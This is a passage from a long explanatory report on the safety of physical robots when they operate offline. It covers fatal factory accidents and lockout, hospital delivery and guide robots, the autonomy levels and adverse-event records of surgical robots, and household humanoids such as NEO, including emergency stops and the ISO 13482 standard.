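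Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, a Japanese regional list of fatal accidents, describes a similar accident from June 2025. An agency worker on a welding line was checking the equipment and leaned in between a transfer robot and the fixture that holds the parts. The robot crushed him against the fixture, and he died in January 2026. The entry does not mention lockout, but as in the earlier cases, he was looking for a problem within the robot's reach while it could still move.

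### When a stopped robot starts again

Several deaths involved a robot that seemed to be at rest. In one case that Layne summarises, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. In another, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck a worker. A third worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools left behind after maintenance, when the moulding machine started its next cycle. None of these robots had been properly powered down or locked out.

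These cases are evidence against letting a robot resume by itself in places where people maintain it. In one of Google's tests of its reasoning model, a humanoid stopped when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear. This is convenient when someone is only passing through, but it could kill a worker lying under a raised load, where a camera may not see them. A robot that has stopped because of a fault or an obstruction should therefore wait until a person on site confirms the restart, even if its sensors detect nobody.

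In one of the Ohio claims, an employee working on an automated guided vehicle reached underneath it for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. People should be able to reach a vehicle's stop button and battery switch without putting any part of their body in its path.

### Humanoids and mobile robots on the factory floor

In 2026, factories still supervise humanoid robots largely by keeping people away from them. Deployed Digit robots have an onboard safety controller and work behind barriers. The Siemens trial cell relied on a light curtain and an operator who confirmed each restart.

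Wheeled robots often share aisles with staff, so fencing each one off is impractical. They typically rely on laser scanners that slow or stop them when something is in the way. Sanders and colleagues concluded from the injury reports that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs. A robot may run over a person's foot even if its scanner detects their torso in time.

Suresh and colleagues describe research on mobile robots that would warn workers as well as detect them. A robot would signal as it approached, taking account of where workers are looking and how noisy the area is. The system could run on the robot or an on-site server. It is a proposal for reducing collisions, and the injury records cannot show whether it works.

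The accidents suggest that a site needs two plans for each robot, one for normal work and one for when somebody has to touch it.

| Robot | Protection during normal work | Before anyone works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Fence or light curtain, local safety controller | Lock out the power supply, release pressure, support the arm |
| Wheeled vehicle | On-board scanners, marked routes | Lower or prop up the load, isolate the battery, block the wheels |
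| Humanoid | Barrier, on-board safety controller | Seat it or hang it from a support, then isolate the battery |

Locking a wall switch in the off position does not cut power to a battery-powered robot, so mobile robots need a switch on the machine itself that staff can lock. The order of the shutdown steps also matters for a humanoid, because it cannot stand without power.

### Gaps in the records

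All of these counts are probably too low. Ohio's state insurance leaves out the self-employed, many temporary or contract workers and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Some injured workers never file a claim because they fear retaliation or do not understand the system. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* reports that injury databases lacked a standard code for robots and gave little detail about how accidents happened.

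The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised its codes, starting with injuries from 2023. The revised codes include one for "autonomous or robotic system failure" and distinguish more clearly between injuries during normal operation and those during maintenance or a malfunction. This will help, but the new code covers only failures, and the robot that killed the die-casting operator may have been working exactly as programmed. None of the changes the bureau lists would record whether a robot had a network connection.

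*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorts 303 accident reports into seven patterns, one of which is sensor and signal communication errors. Both a broken cable between a sensor and its controller and a lost internet connection would fit that pattern, so it cannot show whether offline robots are more dangerous.

The records also lack the number of hours that robots worked. Worldwide, annual installations of industrial robots grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, while American deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years. That suggests the risk per robot fell, but calculating a proper rate would require the hours American robots worked and the time people spent near them. Repairs presumably take up a small part of a robot's working life, so if they account for 59% of the deaths, an hour of repair must be far more dangerous than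 an hour of production, but nobody can calculate how much more without the hours spent on each.

Most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which can run stored programs without the internet, so the lessons about lockout apply directly to offline robots. The records contain little or nothing about robots controlled by VLAs, which are too new to appear in data that end between 2017 and 2022. Customers have run Digit behind barriers, and for far too few hours to estimate how often a humanoid would kill or seriously injure someone working beside it.

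## Hospital trials and adverse event reports

Hospitals use robots to help surgeons operate and to carry supplies. A surgical robot works under a surgeon who has trained on it and can take over, whereas most of the nurses, porters and visitors a delivery robot passes have no responsibility for it. Losing the internet connection therefore matters more for the delivery robot, because the person who usually intervenes may work in another city.

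### Lifts, doors and corridors

A delivery robot can operate lifts and doors by sending them a signal or by using an arm to press buttons and turn handles. Signalling requires a link and suitable equipment in the building, while a robot with an arm can do without both but has to find the button and press it.

Moxi, the hospital robot from Diligent Robotics, uses its arm, and the trade magazine 24x7 reports that the robot can also get through doors that require a badge. Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.1 million deliveries and 125,000 autonomous lift rides, or about one ride for every nine deliveries. These totals don't show how many deliveries needed a person's help.

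Diligent began supplying Moxi 2.0 to hospitals in August 2026. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), the company says that all safety and autonomy functions run on board, so the robot can finish a task without Wi-Fi. It can also switch to the mobile phone network where the hospital's Wi-Fi has dead zones. But if a robot with no link at all needed help, it would still have to rely on whoever was in the corridor.

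TUG, a robot from the Pittsburgh company Aethon, pulls carts of meals, linen and medicine. It controls lifts electronically, and a company vice president says in Aethon's *TUG autonomous mobile robot is mentioned in RIA article* that all its communication runs over Wi-Fi. If the Wi-Fi fails, a TUG on the wrong floor will probably need someone to call the lift for it.

Older doors can make a robot more dependent on a network. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. One door on the route needed a key card, and another opened when somebody waved a hand at a sensor. The researchers installed small motors to swipe a card at the first door and wave a sheet of plastic at the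 second. A central computer triggered the motors and sent the robot its destinations over a 4G mobile network, so a lost signal could leave the doors shut and the robot without its next destination. The door devices also ran out of power, and the exposed key card was a security risk.

| Job | How the robot does it | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding people in a corridor | On-board sensors | None |
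| Using a lift with an arm | Presses the buttons | None |
| Using a lift by signal, as TUG does | Sends a command to the lift | Wi-Fi in the building |
| Opening the Tartu doors | A central computer triggers a motor | Mobile network |
| Getting help from the manufacturer | A technician sees the fault and responds | Internet |

In *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings*, Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2025) run everything on the robot's own computer, including the web page where staff book deliveries, because Wi-Fi can drop out inside lifts and between access points. To use a lift, the robot lets waiting people go first, presses the call button and checks with its laser scanner whether the door is open. It then has six seconds to drive in. Inside, it presses the button for its floor and works out where it is from the lift's acceleration and braking.

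The researchers tested the robot in a care home for elderly people and in a university office building.

| | Care home | Office building |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks | 70 of 79 (88.6%) | 32 of 40 (80.0%) |
| Lift rides | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 22 of 25 (88.0%) |
| Doors | 109 of 115 (94.8%) | 37 of 42 (88.1%) |

Small failure rates add up along a route. At the care home's rates, a trip through two doors and one lift would succeed about 84% of the time if the steps fail independently. The robot could not pass self-closing doors, because it has only one arm and must let go of the handle to drive through. Hospitals have many such doors, since fire doors usually close automatically.

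### When a delivery robot gets stuck

When the delivery robot Moxi arrived at Elmhurst Hospital near Chicago, some nurses worried about what would happen if it broke down or got stuck in a hallway with medication on board, but they became more optimistic after a trial run (Medical Xpress, 2022). Delivery robots do get stuck, and someone has to free them.

In the trial by Schulze and colleagues, 17 of 119 tasks failed. Twice in the office building, the robot misjudged its position, failed to recognise that the lift door was open and kept calling the lift until a person intervened. In the care home's lift, which left less than 4 centimetres to spare when the robot turned, a wrong position estimate could place it inside a wall on its map. The robot then did not move because it calculated that it was already in a collision. It could not correct the estimate without moving, so someone had to free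 it.

A limit on repeated attempts would stop the endless lift calls. The robot already had one for doors, where it gave up after three tries. An offline robot should have a similar limit for every step it can repeat, and should call out to people nearby when it reaches that limit.

Schulze and colleagues conclude that their robot "cannot harm any people" and can run unattended, but this conclusion has to rest on the design of the robot's hardware because the trial is too weak to establish it. A supervisor accompanied the robot throughout, and one lift ride failed after the robot touched an obstacle it had not perceived properly. The researchers report no injuries in 119 tasks, but the true injury rate could still be as high as 2.5% per task at 95% confidence.

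Another care robot, Lio, had a similar success rate, completing 85.5% of its daily deliveries between February and May 2020 (*Lio*, 2020). Network problems, faulty sensors and charging trouble were among the most common causes of failure.

Planners may expect far fewer failures than Lio had. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), a simulation study, assumes that 98% of missions succeed and states that this value does not come from robot records. The hospital robot in the earlier example has the same success rate, failing at four of its 200 daily tasks. At Lio's rate, it would fail at 29. Newer robots may well do better than Lio did in 2020, but a hospital should measure its own robots' failure rate before it decides how many staff it needs.

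Hospital staff may not see this work when a remote support centre does it. Aethon's technicians in Pittsburgh watch its robots around the clock, and the company says they resolve more than 97% of alerts without involving anyone on site. That figure dates from years ago, when Aethon had about 450 robots in use. For the remaining alerts, such as when a bed blocks a hallway, the technicians can ask a hospital employee to move the bed or the robot. Aethon's vice president said that building the robot to recover from every possible problem by itself would be too expensive and complicated.

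Hospital staff would normally deal with about three out of every 100 TUG alerts. Without the internet, they would have to deal with all 100, unless some problems cleared up by themselves. They would also have to find the robot first, since the alert might not reach them.

Researchers have proposed mobile networks as a backup connection for helping robots remotely. *5G Remote Control in Failure Situations of Transport Robots* argues that hospital Wi-Fi usually lacks the coverage, speed and security needed to steer a robot from a distance. A 5G connection avoids the hospital's network, but the reinforced concrete usually used in hospitals can also limit 5G coverage, so the backup may fail in some of the same places as the Wi-Fi.

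Some hospitals already use local supervisors. Scripps Health's *Robotic Carts Help Scripps Hospital Deliver Meals* describes ten TUG robots in La Jolla, California, that staff always monitor on iPads. A worker meets each robot in the lift lobby and takes the meals to the patients. This keeps the robots away from bedsides and puts a person near the lift, where robots often have trouble. The iPads must connect to the robots, but they could do so over a local link.

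Valner and colleagues say that medical staff must be able to halt a robot and get it out of the way. A TUG can carry 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms), so a nurse may be unable to push a loaded one aside when a patient's bed needs to get through. Staff need a way to release the wheels or drive the robot by hand, even without a network.

Even a robot that works well can create extra work for nurses. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a review, describes a study in which TUG cut the average time a pharmacy took to send out an order by 29.6%. But nurses had to take over sorting and storing the medicines from technicians. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* describes research on a delivery robot that staff on an acute medical ward hardly tolerated because it interrupted their work. Staff may also stop using a robot they find unreliable. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle*, a review of 40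 studies, quotes one hospital employee: "If I want something done, I will do it myself."

The pharmacy in the TUG study did not use robots to deliver controlled drugs or medicines needed immediately. Excluding urgent medicines is a simple and effective safeguard when robots work offline, because a robot stuck for an hour with an emergency drug could kill a patient, while the same delay to routine tablets would be a nuisance.

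None of these studies reports how many minutes of staff time each failure took, which a hospital would need to know to compare an offline robot with a connected one. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging network drops, missed docking attempts and recovery times from the start of a long trial.

### BUDD-e, a guide robot with five states

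The robot BUDD-e leads blind and partially sighted people through a hospital. The user holds a handle on a tether, and a motor keeps a steady pull on the tether while the robot adapts to the user's walking speed. *BUDD-e* (Li, Farina and colleagues, 2025) describes the small supervisory program that controls when the robot may move. The program is a state machine, so the robot is always in one of a few defined states and changes state only under set conditions.

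| State | What puts the robot in it | What the robot does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Its position estimate is poor | Stands still | A better estimate |
| Stopped, human | It loses track of the user, the user is too far away, someone requests a stop, or they have arrived | Stands still | A person's confirmation |
| Stopped, robot | Usually an obstacle in the way | Stands still | The robot finds a clear path |
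| Low speed | The start of a walk | Moves off without waiting to match the user's speed | Robot and user are both moving |
| Cruise | Normal travel | Uses the slower of two speeds, one for matching the user and one for avoiding obstacles | One of the stops |

The two kinds of stop have different restart rules because the robot can continue once a trolley has left its path, but only a person can tell whether a user who has let go of the handle is ready to continue. The researchers added the low-speed state because users had walked into the robot before it could pick up speed.

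This program has only five states, so it is small enough for model checking, although the paper does not report a formal proof. A proof would depend on the robot's position estimate being correct. BUDD-e's laser scanner cannot reliably detect steps going down, so the robot uses a stored map to avoid them. If the estimate were wrong and the robot did not detect the error, it could lead a blind person towards a staircase.

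BUDD-e's navigation runs on its own computer, so the stops require power but not a remote server. The robot's 40-kilogram base balances on two wheels and, like a humanoid, could fall if it lost power.

Ten volunteers tried the robot at Niguarda Hospital in Milan and gave it an average usability score of 85.75 out of 100, but one man gave it 52.5 after faults in the tether made him feel insecure. Five people then completed a route from the entrance to the cardiology department in June 2023. In crowded areas, passers-by walked alongside the robot or towards it, and one touched it.

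Members of the research team confirmed each start with a joystick, so the demonstration does not show how a blind person would manage alone. The researchers plan to put a start button on the handle. Volunteers asked for a way to contact staff when something goes wrong. The user may not be able to see whether anyone is nearby, so without a network this would have to be a loud call for help or a radio link within the building.

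### How much surgical robots decide

Most surgical robots copy a surgeon's hand movements and decide nothing. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) assigns one of five levels of autonomy to each of the 49 systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. It counts older robots if the FDA cleared new functions for them in that period.

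| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Cleared systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls it continuously | 42 (86%) |
| 2: Task autonomy | Carries out programmed actions for one task | Chooses the action and supervises | 4 (8%) |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient and can carry it out | Approves the plan and watches | 3 (6%) |
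| 4: High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little help | Intervenes rarely | 0 |
| 5: Full autonomy | Operates alone | Nothing | 0 |

The da Vinci, a widely used robot for keyhole surgery, is at level 1. TSolution One is at level 3. It plans how to shape a patient's bone for a knee or hip implant and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. The other two level 3 systems take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

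Researchers disagree about where the boundaries between levels of autonomy are. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at level 4 because the robot cuts tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. It also places laser eye surgery at level 4. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment, gives a more informative description because it shows which decisions a person still makes. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains, the report considers four functions separately: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In bone milling, the robot generates the plan and executes it, while the surgeon selects the plan and monitors the result.

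### How a surgeon takes over

A surgeon using a level 1 robot can stop it by keeping her hands still. On a da Vinci, the instruments also lock when a sensor in the viewer detects that she has moved her head away. The console is usually in the operating room and connected to the robot's arms by cable, so an internet failure doesn't interrupt her control. Other staff at the table can press an emergency stop.

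At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon decides whether the robot should carry out an action, then watches it and interrupts if necessary. She is better placed than most supervisors in the experiments on reaction times, because she knows the plan, can see the tool and has no other job to do. But a cutting tool can damage a nerve faster than a surprised person can press a button, so limits on where the tool may go have to be built into the robot.

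If the robot cannot continue, the surgical team converts to manual surgery. They release any tissue the instruments are holding, withdraw the instruments and move the arms away from the patient. The surgeon then continues with hand-held keyhole instruments or makes a larger cut. Conversion needs no network, but it requires a surgeon who can do the operation by hand, the right instruments within reach and a team that has practised the change. If surgeons come to operate almost entirely by robot, they may lose some of the manual skill that conversion requires.

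### Gallbladders, bowels and a live appendectomy

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned system that performed part of a gallbladder operation on gallbladders from dead pigs, without a surgeon controlling the instruments. The system used a da Vinci research robot to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, a task the researchers divided into 17 steps.

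The system has two layers, much like a reasoning model paired with a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The upper layer gives short instructions in words, such as "place the next clip", and the lower layer carries them out. If the gripper misses, the upper layer can give a correction, such as "move slightly to the left". Both layers learned from recorded demonstrations, which included recoveries from mistakes.

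The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders without anyone steering it, although a person had to change its instruments. It corrected itself about six times per operation on average. These corrections matter more than the perfect score because they show that the robot can recover from small errors that would otherwise need a surgeon. Eight successes are too few to establish reliability, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. The test also used dead tissue, so it didn't include bleeding or movement from breathing, conditions in which a mistake quickly becomes dangerous.

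An earlier robot, STAR, stitched together the bowels of four live pigs, which survived the week-long study and healed as well as after manual stitching, according to *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a learned system tried to remove the appendix from four live rabbits and succeeded in three. It had trained on 849 demonstrations recorded inside living animals. The robot worked under shared autonomy, with a person and the software both controlling it, so the result does not show what the robot could do alone. With only four rabbits, the true success rate could be as low as 25%.

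The rabbit study also found that prior training on dead tissue did not change any of the system's decisions in the live animals. The success rate in the gallbladder study may therefore overstate how well practice on dead tissue prepares a robot for a living patient.

### What adverse event reports can show

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and anyone else may do so voluntarily.

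*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in 8.6% an instrument moved or operated when it should not have. Surgical teams switched to a non-robotic method in 7.3% of the reported events, restarted the system in 3.1% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%.

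These percentages describe reports, so they don't measure a patient's risk of such an event. The researchers divided the injuries and deaths by an estimate of the number of robotic operations and got about 83 per 100,000, or one in 1,200. That would be the true rate only if hospitals and manufacturers reported every case. If they reported one in five, the true rate would be about one in 240. A lawsuit or news story could also prompt more reports, which could be mistaken for an increase in accidents.

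Adverse event reports rarely establish what caused the harm. A patient may die after a robotic operation because of the disease, the surgeon's decision, a broken instrument or a combination of these. Readers often cannot tell which from a manufacturer's short report, and the FDA does not treat a report as proof that the device was at fault.

For autonomous robots, the larger problem is that the data comes almost entirely from machines under a surgeon's continuous control. The records show that instruments break and that teams sometimes have to finish the operation by hand, but they contain no useful evidence about how often a learned controller would choose the wrong movement.

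### When stopping harms the patient

A factory can usually accept the lost production when a robot stops, but a patient on an operating table may be unable to wait. If a robot stops while its gripper is closing off a bleeding vessel, letting go could cause heavy blood loss, but holding on could damage the tissue. A stop halfway through a row of stitches leaves a gap. Restarting the system also keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

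The safe state therefore depends on the stage of the operation. A milling robot should stop its cutter and withdraw it from the bone, but a robot holding a blood vessel should keep its grip until the surgeon has another clamp in place. Cutting all power with a stop button could be wrong in the second case, so the designer has to plan a separate response for each stage and give the surgeon a way to override it.

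To meet medical standards, a manufacturer must show more than that its robot stops. IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, requires the manufacturer to identify the equipment's essential performance, which means the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk to the patient. The manufacturer must keep that risk acceptable even when a single fault occurs. An emergency stop must not create a new hazard or prevent the actions needed to remove the original one. IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment.

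US clearance of surgical robots relies heavily on the surgeon. The FDA treats all current surgical robots as moderate-risk devices, and 44 of the 49 in Lee and colleagues' review were cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other five had no suitable predecessor, so they went through the De Novo route. Only 19 of the 49 had data from clinical testing, though all three level 3 robots did.

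Lee and colleagues warn that many small changes, each producing a version equivalent to the one before, can add up to a very different machine. They suggest that level 4 and 5 robots might need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. That would make sense for a robot like SRT-H, because its behaviour comes from training data and an older robot's record is weak evidence of how it will behave. A developer also couldn't add Google's current reasoning model to such a robot, because the model's terms exclude safety-critical healthcare.

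A cart that only carries linen or meals is not normally a medical device, so it needs no such clearance and is covered by general machinery and AI law instead. But it can still harm a patient if it stops and blocks a lift during an emergency. Valner and colleagues advise keeping robots close to the wall and away from lifts as much as possible. An offline robot could also follow that rule when it stops, by first moving clear of any lift door or fire door unless someone is in its way.

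## Evidence from homes

A robot that stops across a hallway at home may stay there until the family returns from work or someone trips over it at night, whereas somebody will notice within minutes if a robot blocks a hospital lift. The people at home may also be the least able to deal with the robot. A toddler won't step back from a moving arm, and a person with a walking frame may be unable to.

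Homes are also harder to predict than wards or production lines. There may be a dog asleep behind a door or a parcel on the stairs. Lisondra and colleagues note that many perception models learn from tidy, well-lit rooms and perform worse in cluttered households. They warn that a robot may keep moving along a dim hallway after its cameras have stopped providing useful information. People who are ill or on medication may also give a robot short or unclear instructions.

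### Vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers

Robot vacuum cleaners have worked in homes for more than 20 years, often with nobody watching. They rely on a few simple sensors for basic protection, and robot lawn mowers use similar ones.

| Sensor | How it works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff sensor, on vacuums | Shines infrared light at the floor and measures the reflection | The robot stops and turns away when the reflection disappears, as at the top of a staircase |
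| Bump sensor | Contact pushes in a sprung bumper or cover | The robot stops and turns away |
| Lift sensor | A wheel drops or the cover rises when someone picks the machine up | The wheels stop, and so do a mower's blades |
| Tilt sensor, on mowers | Measures the angle of the body | The blades stop if the mower tips too far |

None of these sensors needs a network connection or has to recognise a child. Some of their errors are harmless. For example, a black rug reflects little infrared light, so a vacuum may treat it as a staircase and stop at its edge.

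Mowers are more dangerous because a bump sensor reacts only after contact, and a small foot may slide under the cover before touching it. The outer edge of a cutting disc 20 centimetres across, turning 2,300 times a minute, moves at about 24 metres a second. If the disc takes a second to stop after someone lifts the mower, a hand can reach it while it is still turning, so the cover also has to keep fingers out. The owner can reduce the risk further by scheduling the mower to run when children and pets are indoors.

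Even a perfect safety record for robot vacuum cleaners would be weak evidence about a humanoid robot's safety. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. NEO, the household humanoid made by 1X, has about 29 joules at its normal walking speed, roughly 160 times as much. It could also pick up a knife, or fall on someone if its motors lost power.

### What runs on board NEO

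NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and can carry 25 kilograms, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*. It has an onboard Nvidia Jetson Thor computer and can connect through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. It uses a model called Redwood AI to learn and repeat chores. 1X calls the language model that handles conversation "built-in", but it is unclear from this term whether the company has moved the model onto the robot since The Robot Report's 2025 account.

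The specifications do not explain what NEO does when it loses every connection. The table gives the likely effects of an internet failure, inferred from the functions 1X lists.

| Function | Likely effect of losing the internet |
|---|---|
| Chores the robot already knows | Continue, if Redwood needs no remote server |
| Spoken instructions | Continue only if speech recognition and the language model are on board |
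| Lights around the ears that show battery level and attention | Continue |
| Plugging itself in to charge | Continues |
| The owner's app | Stops working from outside the home; may work over the home's own Wi-Fi |
| Remote control by the owner, using a virtual reality (VR) headset | Stops working from outside the home |
| Help from 1X's staff | Gone |

The app matters because owners who follow 1X's advice to schedule chores and "come back to a cleaner home everyday" will often be out while the robot works. NEO's battery lasts about four hours. If the robot gets stuck away from its charger at nine in the morning, it could run flat well before anyone comes home at five. The household needs to know whether NEO sits down before the battery runs out.

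Some of NEO's protection is mechanical and works without a connection. The robot has a soft outer body, covered joints that cannot pinch fingers, and motors that pull on tendons to keep the moving parts light. 1X also lists a head injury criterion below 250. This crash-test measure is based on how strongly and for how long a head accelerates. The US crash standard FMVSS 208 allows up to 700 for an average adult dummy and 390 for one representing a one-year-old, so a blow scoring 250 would be comparatively mild.

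However, the specifications do not give the speed of the impact or the part of the robot that hit the head. NEO's hands can move at up to 8 metres a second. At that speed, a hand crosses half a metre in about 0.06 seconds, which is too fast for a parent to press a button. Padding also does not protect people if the robot drops a pan of boiling water.

### Help by appointment

For chores that NEO has not learned, its owner can book a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert, to guide it remotely. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* gives the most detailed account of how this works:

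1. The owner chooses a time for the session.
2. At that time, the owner admits the Expert with a spoken command or through the app.
3. The lights around the robot's ears change colour to show that a person is in control.
4. The Expert, who works in the United States, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and controls its movements with a VR headset.
5. 1X uses the session to train its AI, so that the robot should need less help next time.

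When an Expert connects to the robot only by appointment, a household without internet mainly loses help with new chores. The Expert does not watch the robot at other times, so they would not see it fall overnight even if the household were online.

Losing the connection during a session is more dangerous, because the robot would be partway through a task it could not do alone, perhaps holding a glass dish. It would need a prepared response, such as putting the dish on the nearest stable surface and moving back. A household should ask 1X to demonstrate what NEO does in that situation.

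Early press tests provide almost no evidence about how NEO behaves alone. DroneXL (2025) reported that a remote operator controlled every task in the *Wall Street Journal*'s test. A person also controlled the robot in a press trial that SMARTmania describes, where it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X says that early customers will receive a robot with basic autonomy, and SMARTmania adds that cooking will be blocked at first. This restriction is sensible for an unattended robot because a mistake with a hot stove can start a house fire.

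### A humanoid that would not lie still

On 19 or 20 August 2026, a humanoid robot fell over at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and kept moving on the floor. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), citing a visitor's video on the Chinese portal Cnwest, reported that staff at the stand tried to calm the robot and failed. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes it lying on its back and flailing its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to restrain it and appeared to have trouble switching it off. Mala Bhargava wrote in a Mint column that they had to pin it down to switch it off.

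These accounts confirm the collapse and the struggle, but the cause is unclear. NDTV says only that the remote-control connection "reportedly" failed, RIA Novosti gives no cause, and none of the three quotes the organiser or the robot's maker. A faulty sensor or a bug in the balancing software could look the same on video as a lost connection.

If the connection did fail, a watchdog on the robot should have stopped it, as happened in all twelve Siemens trials. Whatever the cause, the people struggling with the Beijing robot had engineering experience and were standing beside it, so a grandparent alone with a similar machine would have a harder time.

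### Where to put the off switch

In a column, Bhargava calls for a physical switch that cuts power to the robot's movements and works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. Cutting power would have been right for the Beijing robot once it was on the floor, because it could not fall any further. But if a robot is standing over a child, cutting power could make it fall on the child.

The manual from AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, warns that pressing the emergency stop button on the remote control makes every joint lose its force, so the robot collapses. It therefore tells users to keep a protective cage around the robot, avoid cramped or crowded spaces, and press the button only in an emergency. Few families could follow these instructions in a kitchen, although they may suit a laboratory.

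A household humanoid should have one button with two responses. If the robot is upright, pressing the button should make it sit down and then cut the power. If it is already on the floor, the button should cut the power immediately. A tilt sensor and a small safety controller could select the response without a learned model.

The position of the button also matters. A button on the chest is out of reach when the robot is lying face down, and pressing it on a flailing robot means reaching between its arms. Small radio buttons beside the bed, in the kitchen and around a frail resident's neck would avoid both problems, and they need only a local link. The robot should also sit down if it loses the signal from any of them, since a dead battery would otherwise go unnoticed until somebody needed the button.

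NEO's specifications do not mention an off switch, but the robot may well have one, because a specification list can leave out features described in the manual. Buyers should find out where the switch is and what the robot does when someone presses it, then try it with the internet router unplugged.

Stairs need a separate precaution. A robot vacuum can only stop at the top step, but a humanoid could stumble there and fall onto somebody below. A stair gate would keep out a robot on wheels, but 1X advertises that its humanoid NEO can "get the door", so the gate would need a latch that the robot cannot open.

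### ISO 13482 in the home

The main safety standard for household robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. Its mobile servant robot category fits a machine like NEO. The manufacturer must consider a list of hazards, including collisions, loss of balance, battery faults and wrong decisions by the robot. For each hazard, the manufacturer first tries to remove it through design, then adds protection such as stops and speed limits, and finally warns users about any remaining risk. The standard also sets minimum performance levels for safety functions, on the same a to e scale used for factory machinery.

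Warnings are the weakest of these measures in a home because visitors and toddlers can come near the robot without having read the manual. In a factory, an employer can train everyone who works near a robot and keep everyone else out.

ISO 13482 excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. NEO's specifications give a top running speed of 6.2 metres a second, or about 22 kilometres an hour, so 1X would have to limit its speed to bring it within the standard. A limit would be wise anyway, since a robot doesn't need to run in a living room. The specifications list no certificate for ISO 13482, though 1X may have or obtain one.

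The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 also predates VLAs. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that ISO's robot standards cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises when it should decline to act. Their criticism is somewhat too broad, because ISO 13482 does treat wrong decisions as a hazard. However, manufacturers still have no agreed way to show that a learned controller rarely makes such decisions. ISO has been working on a revision that extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, but a wider scope would not by itself provide such a test.

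### Privacy against outside help

Privacy is a strong reason to process a home robot's data on board. An Expert sees the home from about the eye level of an adult. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits, but SMARTmania notes that blurring a face does not hide the letters on a table. Reports differ on what the room limits do. SMARTmania describes rooms that the robot never enters, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes rooms that it may not enter under remote control. Only the second kind of limit would let the robot clean a bathroom without an Expert seeing inside.

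Ynetnews quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying that the company cannot improve its NEO robot without customers' data. Sharing data is optional, though, and SMARTmania reports that 1X promises NEO also works for customers who don't share it.

Local processing does not guarantee privacy. NEO stores information to personalise its behaviour, so a burglar or a curious guest might be able to access it. A robot could also save its recordings during an outage and upload them later. A household that wants to keep its data at home has to turn off uploading as well as remote control.

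Staying offline may also mean relying on a less capable model. Eide and Holt summarise tests by Google DeepMind in which smaller models that could run on a robot scored lower on physical safety than large cloud models. Even large models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro broke at least 30% of the safety constraints when they had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

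For most households, the evidence favours keeping video and audio on the robot. Remote staff who connect by appointment cannot respond to an emergency, and protections that must act quickly have to run on the robot anyway. This is less clear for a frail person living alone, because there may be nobody else to discover that the robot has fallen against the bedroom door.

A household can allow limited remote access to its robot. For example, the robot could send a relative a short message such as "stopped in the hallway, needs help", with no picture. The message would be small enough for a weak mobile signal and would not show the inside of the home. If the robot also sent a message every day, the relative would know to phone when the connection failed and no message arrived.

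### Trials in homes, and months of use

Figure ran the largest recent test of a humanoid in real homes and published the results, for its Helix 2.5 model, on 17 September 2026. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot worked in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that had not been used in its training. It tidied living rooms, folded towels and put them away, and made beds. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

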